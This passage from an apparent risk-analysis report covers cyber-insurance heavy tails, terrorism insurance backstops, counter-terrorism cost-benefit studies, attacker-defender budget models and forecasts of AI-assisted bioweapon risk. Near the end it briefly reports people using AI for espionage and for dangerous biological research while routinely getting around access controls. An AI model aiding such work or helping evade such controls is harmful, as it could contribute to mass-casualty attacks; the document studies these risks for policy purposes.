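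The main evidence for a finite average comes from French police data. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyses 60,985 losses from complaints made between July 2015 and April 2019 to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. It estimates α at 1.24 (range 1.21 to 1.26) and concludes that this risk meets a necessary condition for insurance. The sample is far larger than the others, but the median loss was only €522, most victims were probably individuals, and most complaints concerned fraud. The largest loss was about €8 million, a small fraction of what NotPetya cost Merck. The data are therefore weak evidence about attacks on large companies, though they are good evidence about everyday cybercrime.

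Even for these losses, the result depends on the method. When Dacorogna and colleagues used a standard technique to fit the number and size of large losses together, they estimated α at about 1.02, with a range that included 1. They prefer 1.24 because it matches the very largest losses better. The choice greatly affects the average loss. Losses above €10,000 exceed that threshold by about €43,000 on average with the higher estimate of α, and by about €480,000 with the lower one.

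None of these datasets shows convincingly whether α for large companies is above or below 1, but an insurer would have a problem either way. At 1.24, the most favourable estimate, a pool of 100 cuts the chance of a very large bill by only about two-thirds, whereas at 2 it would cut it by 99%. The studies also estimate α from the losses of individual companies, so an insurer can't use it to work out how many of its customers one attack might hit at once.

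### Real losses have a limit

No loss can be infinite. There is only so much money in the world, and a company can't lose more than it owns plus what its insurers and creditors cover. The average loss is therefore always finite, and the theorem in its original form does not apply.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the financial world is finite but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better. They warn that adding a cap can give varying or misleading results. With α = 0.65, raising the cap from 1,000 to a million times the smallest loss raises the average from about 30 to about 360 times the smallest loss. The data seldom indicate where the cap should be, so the analyst's choice of cap largely determines the expected loss.

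Capping losses also leaves part of the penalty for sharing them. Chen and colleagues (2024) show that if two firms share capped losses equally, each is still more likely to face a bill above any given amount up to half the cap. With 100 firms, this is certain only for amounts up to a hundredth of the cap. A high cap therefore does little to help a small pool, but a low cap can make sharing reduce risk again in a large one. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age*, conclude that spreading catastrophic cyber losses doesn't help insurers even when the losses are capped. That conclusion is too broad, because it can't be true of a large pool with a low cap.

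Insurers can create a low cap themselves by limiting what each policy pays. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 independent claims for losses with α = 1 and a minimum of $10,000. Without a limit, the expected total is infinite. If each policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer expects to pay about $560 million, with a standard deviation of about $13 million. If the limit is $100 million, it expects to pay about $1.02 billion, with a standard deviation of about $140 million. The higher limit less than doubles the expected claims but makes the standard deviation more than ten times as large.

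So policy limits largely solve the insurer's problem of heavy tails by leaving the largest losses with the customer, who most needs insurance against them. A big company can buy layers of cover from many insurers, as Merck did, but each insurer will limit its own layer for the same reason.

A payout limit on each policy also doesn't control how many customers claim at once, so a flaw that many of them share could still ruin the insurer.

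### What insurers exclude

Insurers deal with simultaneous claims partly by refusing to cover their likely causes. Since the end of March 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required new and renewed stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or ability to function. The exclusion is clearer than the old wording about warlike action in the Merck case, and it removes cover for the kind of attack most likely to cause thousands of claims on one day.

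However, customers may have trouble knowing when the exclusion applies, because someone has to establish that a state was behind the attack. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. A criminal group might also do as much damage without any state's backing, particularly if AI supplies the skill it lacks, and the insurer would still have to pay.

AI also creates uncertainty about what existing policies cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent coverage", meaning that existing cyber and liability policies may have to pay for losses that agents cause, although insurers didn't consider agents when setting the price. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies, which protects them but leaves their customers without cover.

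Trout and colleagues are most concerned about losses that occur together. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. They advise insurers to exclude failures at these providers for now, because the market can't yet insure that risk. They also doubt that insurers can start with limited cover and expand it as claims data accumulate, as they usually do. The length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so three years of claims data would come mostly from much weaker systems. They suggest basing prices partly on tests of each system.

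They believe that policies covering billions of dollars of AI losses are possible by 2030 if insurers work together on data, standards and catastrophe models. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so it has an interest in this market growing. But the report also acknowledges that private cover has limits. For the most extreme risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or the collapse of critical infrastructure, it calls for new institutions, catastrophe bonds and government support.

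### Where more capital could come from

Cyber insurance is still a small business. It brought in about 0.8% of American property and casualty premiums in 2022, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Swiss Re Institute's *Cyber insurance* (2022) put worldwide losses from cyberattacks in 2020 at around $945 billion. Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), estimates that insurance covers less than a tenth of cyber losses. The institute concluded that cyber risk doesn't meet all the conditions for insurability and that this limits how far the market can grow.

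*The Supply of Cyber Risk Insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2023) found that the American market depends on large insurance groups that can move capital between their own companies. The paper tested this using a 2017 change in how the United States taxed reinsurance from foreign companies in the same group. Outside capital is expensive because cyber losses have heavy tails, their distribution is not well known, and customers know more than insurers about their own security. The size of the insurance groups therefore limits how much cyber cover they can sell.

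Insurers can raise outside money by selling catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest well above the normal rate. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Insurers have used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s. The London insurer Beazley arranged the first one for cyber risk in January 2023. It was worth $45 million and covered Beazley if claims from a single catastrophe exceeded $300 million.

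This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that firms with extremely heavy-tailed losses may gain by passing them to outsiders. World financial markets are large enough to absorb a loss that would bankrupt an insurer. Investors also like hurricane bonds because hurricanes are largely unrelated to the rest of their holdings. Cyber bonds may not have this advantage, since an attack that disabled banks or cloud services around the world could also bring down share prices. Investors are also as uncertain about α as insurers are, so they will either ask for a high return or buy little.

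### Should the state pay for the largest losses?

A state backstop is a promise that the government will pay part of insurers' losses above a certain level. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, many insurers excluded it, and lenders became reluctant to finance large buildings without cover. Congress responded in November 2002 with the main American example of a backstop, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to sharing the largest losses.

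The programme takes effect when the government certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay $400 million, and could recover some or all of it later through a surcharge on policies. Neither insurers nor the government has to pay for losses beyond a total of $100 billion a year. The programme is temporary, and the renewal Congress passed in 2019 runs until 31 December 2027.

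The programme can already cover cyber policies, but only for attacks that count as terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and must be intended to coerce the American public or influence the US government. The damage must also occur in the United States, with a few exceptions such as American aircraft and embassies. An attack like NotPetya, which was aimed at another country and spread by accident, would probably not qualify, nor would an attack by criminals who wanted only money. A backstop for cyber catastrophes would therefore need to depend on the size of the damage rather than the attacker's motive.

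The best argument for a government backstop is that a government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades, so unlike a pool of insurers, it doesn't need to hold the money in advance. It would probably have to help after a large enough attack anyway, and by agreeing the terms beforehand it could demand better security in return. Trout and colleagues add that withdrawing insurance could do more harm than the attack. In their worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage sets off an economic slowdown, insurers suddenly withdraw cover, and the economy loses several trillion dollars.

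There are also good arguments against a government backstop. Companies and insurers that expect the government to pay may spend less on preventing attacks. This is a particular concern with cyber risk because firms already have too little reason to prevent losses that they pass on to others. A backstop priced too low for the risk would also undercut catastrophe bonds and other private cover, and the government has no better data for setting the price. NotPetya, the largest attack so far, didn't require a backstop, since large companies outside Ukraine absorbed their losses without public money. A backstop also doesn't prevent damage. It can pay for new computers and lost sales, but if hospitals or water supplies stop working, much of the harm is not financial.

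Much depends on how large losses must be before the government starts to pay. If it started at a few hundred million dollars, taxpayers would cover losses that private insurers can already handle with limits and reinsurance. With a threshold in the tens of billions, insurers would keep those losses, and the government would pay only where private capital is likely to run out. The government could also restrict the backstop to policies that require basic security measures, such as prompt software updates and offline backups, and charge an annual fee for it. The price would still be uncertain, but these conditions would give companies a reason to reduce the risk before an attack.

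## Counter-terrorism spending after 2001: worst cases against cost-benefit analysis

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, but it spent far more on trying to prevent attacks. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) estimate that domestic counter-terrorism cost about $25 billion a year before the attacks and about $100 billion a year a decade or so later, in 2010 dollars. Of the $75 billion increase, federal agencies spent $50 billion, intelligence services $15 billion, and states and cities $10 billion. Whether this was too much depends largely on how one treats attacks that have never happened, such as a nuclear explosion in New York.

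### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney attended a briefing about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind, reading from his 2006 book in the PBS interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, quoted Cheney as saying that if there was a 1% chance that the story was true, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind argued that this rule separated analysis from action and made suspicion alone enough reason to act.

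The argument for it is reasonable. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that an atomic explosion at Grand Central Station in New York would cost $5 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $50 billion, so it would be worth spending a great deal to find out what the scientists were doing without waiting for proof, which might come only with the explosion.

But treating the 1% as a certainty would justify spending up to $5 trillion, a hundred times the expected loss. It also makes a 1% threat look as urgent as a 90% threat, so officials can't decide which to deal with first. A response such as a war may itself have more than a 1% chance of ending in disaster, and the same rule would treat that disaster as certain. Friedman's *Terrible Ifs* applies a similar objection by the law professor Cass Sunstein to security policy: resources are limited, so guarding against one danger leaves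 less money for guarding against others.

Nobody could literally treat every 1% threat as a certainty, and Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration obviously did not. Applying the rule even loosely requires some idea of which threats reach 1%. The FBI was following up more than 5,000 terrorism tips a day, according to Mueller and Stewart, while 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States came to light in the twelve years after the attacks. If tips arrived at that rate throughout, there were about 400,000 for every case. An ordinary tip is therefore far below a 1% threat, and finding the few that reach that level requires analysis.

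### How many attacks would justify the money?

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, start from the cost of security and work backwards. They calculate how many attacks there would have to be each year, without any security measures, for the spending to pay for itself:

attacks needed = annual cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss per attack).

They assume that older security measures and a more watchful public already removed 45% of the risk, and that the extra $75 billion removed another 50%. They consider this generous to the new spending, because governments usually adopt the most cost-effective measures first. In one study they cite, reporting suspicious packages at shopping centres reduced the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances cost far more and reduced it by only 15%.

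An attack like the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 costs about $500 million, mostly because the hunt for the bombers disrupted the city for days. Dividing $75 billion by half of $500 million gives 300 such attacks a year, and the new measures would have to stop 150 of them. The table applies the formula to other attacks and to the FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget, which Mueller and Stewart assume removes 90% of the risk.

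| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion a year | Attacks needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 33 a year |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
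| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 300 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the $75 billion was not justified, since it would have had to prevent an implausible number of attacks to be worth the money. They are more open to the FBI's budget, because some people may well expect an attack like that of 2001 every 60 years. They approve of hardened cockpit doors but object to air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counter-terrorism work and, in their view, add almost no safety.

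An earlier version of the calculation gave a higher figure. The abstract of Mueller and Stewart's 2011 paper, reproduced by Schneier (2011) in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, put the break-even point at 1,667 attacks a year like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010. Crikey's *How do you measure the effectiveness of spending* explains that this assumed damage of $100 million per attack and a 45% reduction in risk. On those assumptions, the spending would break even by preventing 750 of the 1,667 attacks that would otherwise occur each year. By 2014, Mueller and Stewart had raised their estimate of the damage from such a bomb to about $500 million, which is the main reason the break-even point fell to 300.

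In the same abstract, Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of "probability neglect". They say officials concentrated on the worst cases, added probabilities that they should have multiplied, exaggerated what terrorists could do, and ranked risks against one another without asking whether any was large in absolute terms. In the published paper, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they call avoiding overreaction "by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure". The wars that followed the 2001 attacks are the obvious example of what they mean by overreaction. Their 2014 estimate of $200 billion for the attacks excludes the cost of those wars.

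### Deterrence and past attack rates

Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the twelve years after September 2001. Attacks may have been rare because the security worked, so we can't tell directly from this count how many people would have died without it.

They do give a rough idea of how effective the defences would have to be. If all security measures together prevented 95% of deaths, as Mueller and Stewart assume, about 380 people would have died without them, or 32 a year. American agencies commonly value a life at $7 million or so, which makes 32 lives worth roughly $220 million. The Cato Institute's *Counter Terrorism Spending* calculates that total counter-terrorism spending after 2001 would have had to save 188,740 lives to break even, and compares this with the 172 people murdered by terrorists in the United States from 2002 to 2017. To save that many lives,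 the spending would have had to prevent more than 99.9% of the killings that would otherwise have happened. Deterrence alone is unlikely to have achieved this, at least for shootings and ordinary bombs, which need little preparation and have countless possible targets.

Mueller and Stewart accept that security deterred some people. Those who wanted to attack the American military at home, for example, usually chose recruiting offices in cities over well-guarded bases. But this also shows how easily a determined attacker can find another target. They add that there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were working. On whether the government foiled other plots in secret, they note that agencies usually publicise their successes. The reporter Dana Priest asked officials for examples of such plots that her newspaper could print, even in general terms,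 and received none.

Arguments from past attack rates are much weaker for catastrophes. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes a calculation that terrorism deaths in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to approach one a year per 100,000 people, a common threshold for unacceptable risk. A single nuclear explosion could cause that rise. Even the 2001 attacks cost as much as 400 Boston bombings, by Mueller and Stewart's figures, so the average of past losses depends mainly on whether the period includes 2001.

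Suppose, for illustration, that without the extra measures the United States could expect one Boston-size attack a year, one London-size attack every five years and one like that of 2001 every 20 years. Suppose also that a nuclear explosion could be expected in a port every 200 years and at Grand Central every 500 years. The expected loss would be $26.5 billion a year, and halving it would save about $13 billion, far less than the $75 billion spent. The two nuclear attacks would account for $15 billion of the expected loss. If the explosion at Grand Central were expected once every 37 years, the spending would roughly break even.

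We can't tell from history which figure is closer. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb, but if the chance were 3% a year, there would still be a 9% chance of going 80 years without such an attack. Mueller and Stewart consider the likelihood very small, and they may well be right, but they have to argue this from how hard it is to get and use a bomb. Even if they are wrong, a nuclear threat would justify spending only on measures that reduce it, not on body scanners.

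Risk aversion makes little difference. Under the textbook assumption used earlier for the owners facing the rare risk, a $5 trillion loss to a country with $100 trillion counts as less than 3% larger than its money value. A case for much higher spending therefore has to rest on a higher probability, or on harms not included in the $5 trillion.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Mueller and Stewart examine whether total spending was too high. Officials also had to divide the money among thousands of possible targets and methods, and for this they often used a formula that Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write as

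risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence.

The three factors are called threat, vulnerability and consequence. Their product is the expected loss from one kind of attack. The same calculation works well for earthquakes and machine failures. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a more elaborate version to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would release them. Experts estimated the probability of each step of an attack, including the terrorists' own choices of target and agent.

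An adaptive attacker makes the formula unreliable because threat and vulnerability depend on the defence. If guards watch a gate half the time, they will catch half the intruders who come at random, but none of those who first watch the guards. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores such correlations. He adds that the resulting scores can't show how best to divide a budget. The site with the highest score may be one that more money would do little to protect.

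*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how a ranking of likely attacks can become wrong because the attacker knows it. In its example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem too likely to fail, and chooses the third. The attacks that the experts considered most likely therefore have no chance of happening, however good the experts were.

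Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can still do research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. B looks like the attacker's better option, so the formula favours defending against B alone. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, there is a 60% chance that B succeeds and a 12% chance (40% × 30%) that A does. Defending against B alone then leaves an expected 180,000 deaths, while defending against both leaves 144,000.

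AI is making this kind of research cheaper, as the 2025 espionage campaign with Claude showed.

Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent the following record of attacks by elite and ordinary terrorists:

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

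Both groups succeed more often with B, and A's overall success rate is four times as high only because the elite attackers mostly used it. A defender who sees only the totals will protect against A. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The example is contrived, since elite attackers who knew how well B worked would surely have tried it more than 11 times, but it shows that a success rate may reflect who used a method more than how easy the method is.

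### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed DHS's 2006 assessment and recommended in 2008 that nobody use it for decisions until DHS corrected it. Its main objection was that DHS had assumed the probabilities of terrorists' choices at the start, as if terrorists were a natural hazard, when the analysis should have calculated those probabilities. The council also criticised DHS for reporting only relative risks, which left readers unable to tell how large any risk was.

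Five members of the review committee added a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that the method would have made the 2001 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied a small probability for the target by another for the weapon. But any exact plot is improbable, and if there are 10,000 plots, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one happens is still about 1%. Multiplying the probabilities is harmless as long as the analyst then adds up all the plots.

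DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they estimated probabilities. It also argued that the council's alternatives amounted to worst-case planning, because they assumed an attacker who knew which choices would do the most harm. DHS pointed out that even the government, with its sophisticated models, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. This second argument is a good one, but it depends on terrorists lacking expertise that AI may increasingly supply.

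Ezell and colleagues argued that analysts can estimate probabilities for the present defences and revise them whenever the defences change. They also argued that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951, American intelligence called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", but the people who had agreed on that phrase meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know if the terrorists know more than they do. They cited research in which experts' political forecasts did slightly worse than random guesses. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Bennett had managed the DHS assessment and Brown had served on the committee that criticised it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made almost the opposite complaint to that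 of Parnell and colleagues. It said the official assessments dwelt on the most damaging scenarios and paid little attention to what terrorists were known to want or be able to do.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Ezell and colleagues propose revising the probabilities after each change in defences, which amounts to predicting the attacker's response by judgement. Brown and Cox would calculate that response where possible and hedge where it can't be calculated. Judgement may be good enough for comparing two or three plans. But nobody can question the experts again about each of thousands of ways to divide a budget, so comparing those requires some model of the attacker.

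### Two sites and a budget of five

Cox recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that lets the attacker gain the least. For example, suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of 100 at a large site and 40 at a small one. An attack on either site succeeds with probability 1/(1 + spending on that site), so an attack on an undefended site always succeeds. The defender has 5 to spend, and there will be one attack.

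If each site has a fixed 50% chance of being the target, the defender should spend until the last bit of money saves as much at one site as at the other. This happens when

100/(1+x)² = 40/(1+y)²,

where x is spending on the large site and y is spending on the small one. So 1+x must be √2.5, or 1.58, times 1+y. Since the two add up to 7, x is about 3.3 and y about 1.7. The expected loss is then 23.3 if the attacker chooses the large site and 14.7 if the attacker chooses the small one, for an average of 19.

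An attacker who can see the defences will choose the large site, so the true expected loss is 23.3. The defender can lower it by moving money from the small site to the large one until both are equally attractive targets. With 4 spent on the large site and 1 on the small one, the expected loss from an attack on either is 20 (100/5 and 40/2). Moving money in either direction from there would make one site a better target.

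| Spending on large and small site | Expected loss at large site | Expected loss at small site | Average if the target is random | Loss if the attacker picks the better target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 16.7 | 40 | 28.3 | 40 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 20 | 28.6 |
| 3.3 and 1.7 | 23.3 | 14.7 | 19 | 23.3 |
| 4 and 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first row shows the result of planning only for the worst case. The defender protects the large site so well that the attacker goes to the small one and does twice as much damage as under the best split. The last row also partly addresses DHS's complaint about worst-case planning. Preparing for a clever attacker raises the expected loss from 19 to 20 if the target turns out to be random, while assuming a random target raises it from 20 to 23.3 if the attacker is clever.

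Expected-loss reasoning still works in this example if the probabilities are right. An analyst who put the chance of an attack on the large site at 71% (five in seven) would also choose 4 and 1. The mistake was to set that chance at 50% before considering the defences.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses this problem more generally, starting with sites that are independent in the sense that money spent on one does nothing for the others. With the success formula used here, the best split for any number of defended sites makes the expected loss at each equal to

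(total of the possible losses) ÷ (number of sites + budget).

For the two sites, that is 140/7, or 20. Sites where the expected loss would be below this level even without any defence should get nothing. For instance, a defender with only 1.5 to spend should put it all into the large site, which lowers the expected loss there to 40, the same as at the small one.

### Unknown aims and too many targets

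The 4 and 1 split limits the expected loss to 20 whatever the attacker wants, but it can be wasteful if the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims. If the attacker cares only about the small site, perhaps because it is a symbol, spending all 5 there would reduce the expected loss to 6.7. But if the defender does this and the attacker hits the undefended large site, the loss is 100. The limit also applies only to sites the defender has thought of. An undefended third site worth 60 would be the attacker's best target.

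Defensive spending can also show an attacker which sites are weak. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell considers a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are weak. Strengthening a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal the weakness. The defender may then do better to leave the site as it is than to strengthen it only partly.

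Defence is even harder when there are many targets. Suppose there are 100 small sites worth 40 each, as well as the large one, and the budget is still 5. The best split gives each small site about 0.03, and the attacker's expected damage is still 38.7, so guarding sites achieves almost nothing. A government trying to protect every shopping centre and railway station is in roughly this position.

Powell's second setting suggests a solution, because the defender can also pay for border security, intelligence or counter-terrorist operations that protect every site at once. Suppose the defender spends 1.5 on the large site, which makes all the sites equally attractive, and the other 3.5 on intelligence. If intelligence reduces the success of any attack by the same formula, 1/(1 + spending), the value of the attacker's best option falls to 40/4.5, or 8.9. That is probably too optimistic, since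 finding an unknown plotter is harder than guarding a known site. But even if each unit spent on intelligence were only a fifth as effective, the figure would be 23.5, still far below 38.7. Mueller and Stewart prefer the FBI to body scanners for much the same reason. Scanners work only against attackers who carry a weapon through an airport, while investigators can follow a plot whatever its target and adapt when the plotters change their plans.

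## An engineered pandemic: a loss that later years may not repair

The costliest attack that Mueller and Stewart considered, a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, would devastate one city, and the terrorists would need another bomb to attack a second. A contagious disease could keep spreading without further effort by the attacker. NotPetya spread in a similar way, but companies could recover by reinstalling the software on their computers, while deaths in an epidemic are permanent.

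The size of an outbreak depends largely on how many people each patient infects. If the average is 0.9, ten initial cases lead to about 100 in all before the outbreak dies out. If it is 2, the number of new cases doubles with each round of infection, and a single case leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round. A small difference in the average can therefore separate a local outbreak from a worldwide one, which helps explain why deaths from epidemics have a heavy tail. Defenders can use rapid testing and cleaner indoor air to lower the average for many diseases, whether they come from an attacker, a laboratory accident or nature.

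A society can recover from even a very bad pandemic. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but most economies were growing again by 2021. The loss would be unrecoverable if so many people died that societies collapsed permanently or, in the extreme case, if humanity died out. Forecasters can draw on some experience of smaller epidemics, but they have none of human extinction.

### Forecasts with and without AI

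The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study, then the largest of its kind, of how much experts think AI might add to the risk of biological weapons. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities or if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

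The one-year column gives the median expert's answers. The other columns extend them to n years with the formula 1 − (1−p)^n, assuming the yearly chance p stays constant.

| Situation | One year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% | 53% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% | 47% |
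| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% | 18% |

The safeguards include protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and a law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The institute also mentions requiring the most advanced models to remain proprietary, so users can't download them and remove the protections.

On these figures, the safeguards lower the yearly chance by 0.85 percentage points. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the safeguards would save an average of 850 lives a year, worth about $6 billion at the earlier value of $7 million per life. The true value would be higher, because 100,000 deaths is only the threshold. If one epidemic in 100 killed 100 million people and the others killed 100,000 each, the average death toll would be 11 times the threshold, and the safeguards would be worth 11 times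 as much. So even with an agreed probability, the expected loss depends mostly on the few worst cases.

The 50-year figures show how a small yearly risk accumulates, but they aren't forecasts. The experts considered only 2028, and the yearly chance could rise or fall after that. If it started at 0.3% and fell by a twentieth each year, the total chance would never exceed about 6%. Uncertainty about the yearly chance can also lower the total. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2.9%, it averages 1.5%, but the chance over 50 years is 41%, compared with 53% if the yearly chance were known to be 1.5%.

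### How much current models help beginners

Most of the experts thought AI would not match a top team on the virology test until after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched one. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their median forecast should then have been 1.5%. But the test has only written questions, and making a weapon also takes laboratory work.

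*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skill directly. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

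So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The true success rate with AI could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Participants with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range again included no effect.

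The result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict it. Their median prediction was a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

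Even the 0.3% figure from before the trial results is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, which would suggest a figure near 1.5% because AI had already passed the virology test by then. The two studies used different forecasters, and passing the test may have meant less than the experts had assumed, so the 1.5% is a rough guide at best. The later forecasts also included laboratory accidents, and the middle half of them ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

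There are two reasons to expect more help from newer models. First, lack of manual skill was only part of the reason so few trial participants succeeded. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined their conversations with the AI and found that it had often given wrong advice. The models of 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes. Second, AI already helps novices a great deal with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though just 57 people took part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks.

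The companies that make the newest models disagree about how much they help, partly because they have asked different questions:

- Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that the company's Fable 5 model could give a malicious user abilities that the person could not find anywhere else.
- In its tests of Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.
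- OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to think of new biological threats, and they found it weak at this, according to the company's report as quoted by Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.
- Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither the company's Beam model nor a competitor, Kimi K3, offered novices material help. But its trial was very small, lasted five hours and tested only written plans.

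These findings are compatible if current models help people with some training more than complete beginners, and help more with known dangers than with new ones. A large laboratory trial with 2026 models would be better evidence than any of these assessments.

Some people with the necessary training are already trying to use AI for dangerous research. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic stopped five groups or individuals whose work might have supported biological weapons. The company did not think an attack was imminent, but it concluded that state actors of concern were connected with significant research of this kind and routinely got around its access controls. It also said intent was hard to establish because much of the same research can serve medicine.

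### Weitzman's dismal theorem

There is almost no evidence about how likely the worst outcomes are, such as the collapse of societies. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this ignorance can dominate the calculation of expected loss. His "dismal theorem" comes from a paper about climate change, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008), but it applies to any rare catastrophe whose size has no known upper limit.

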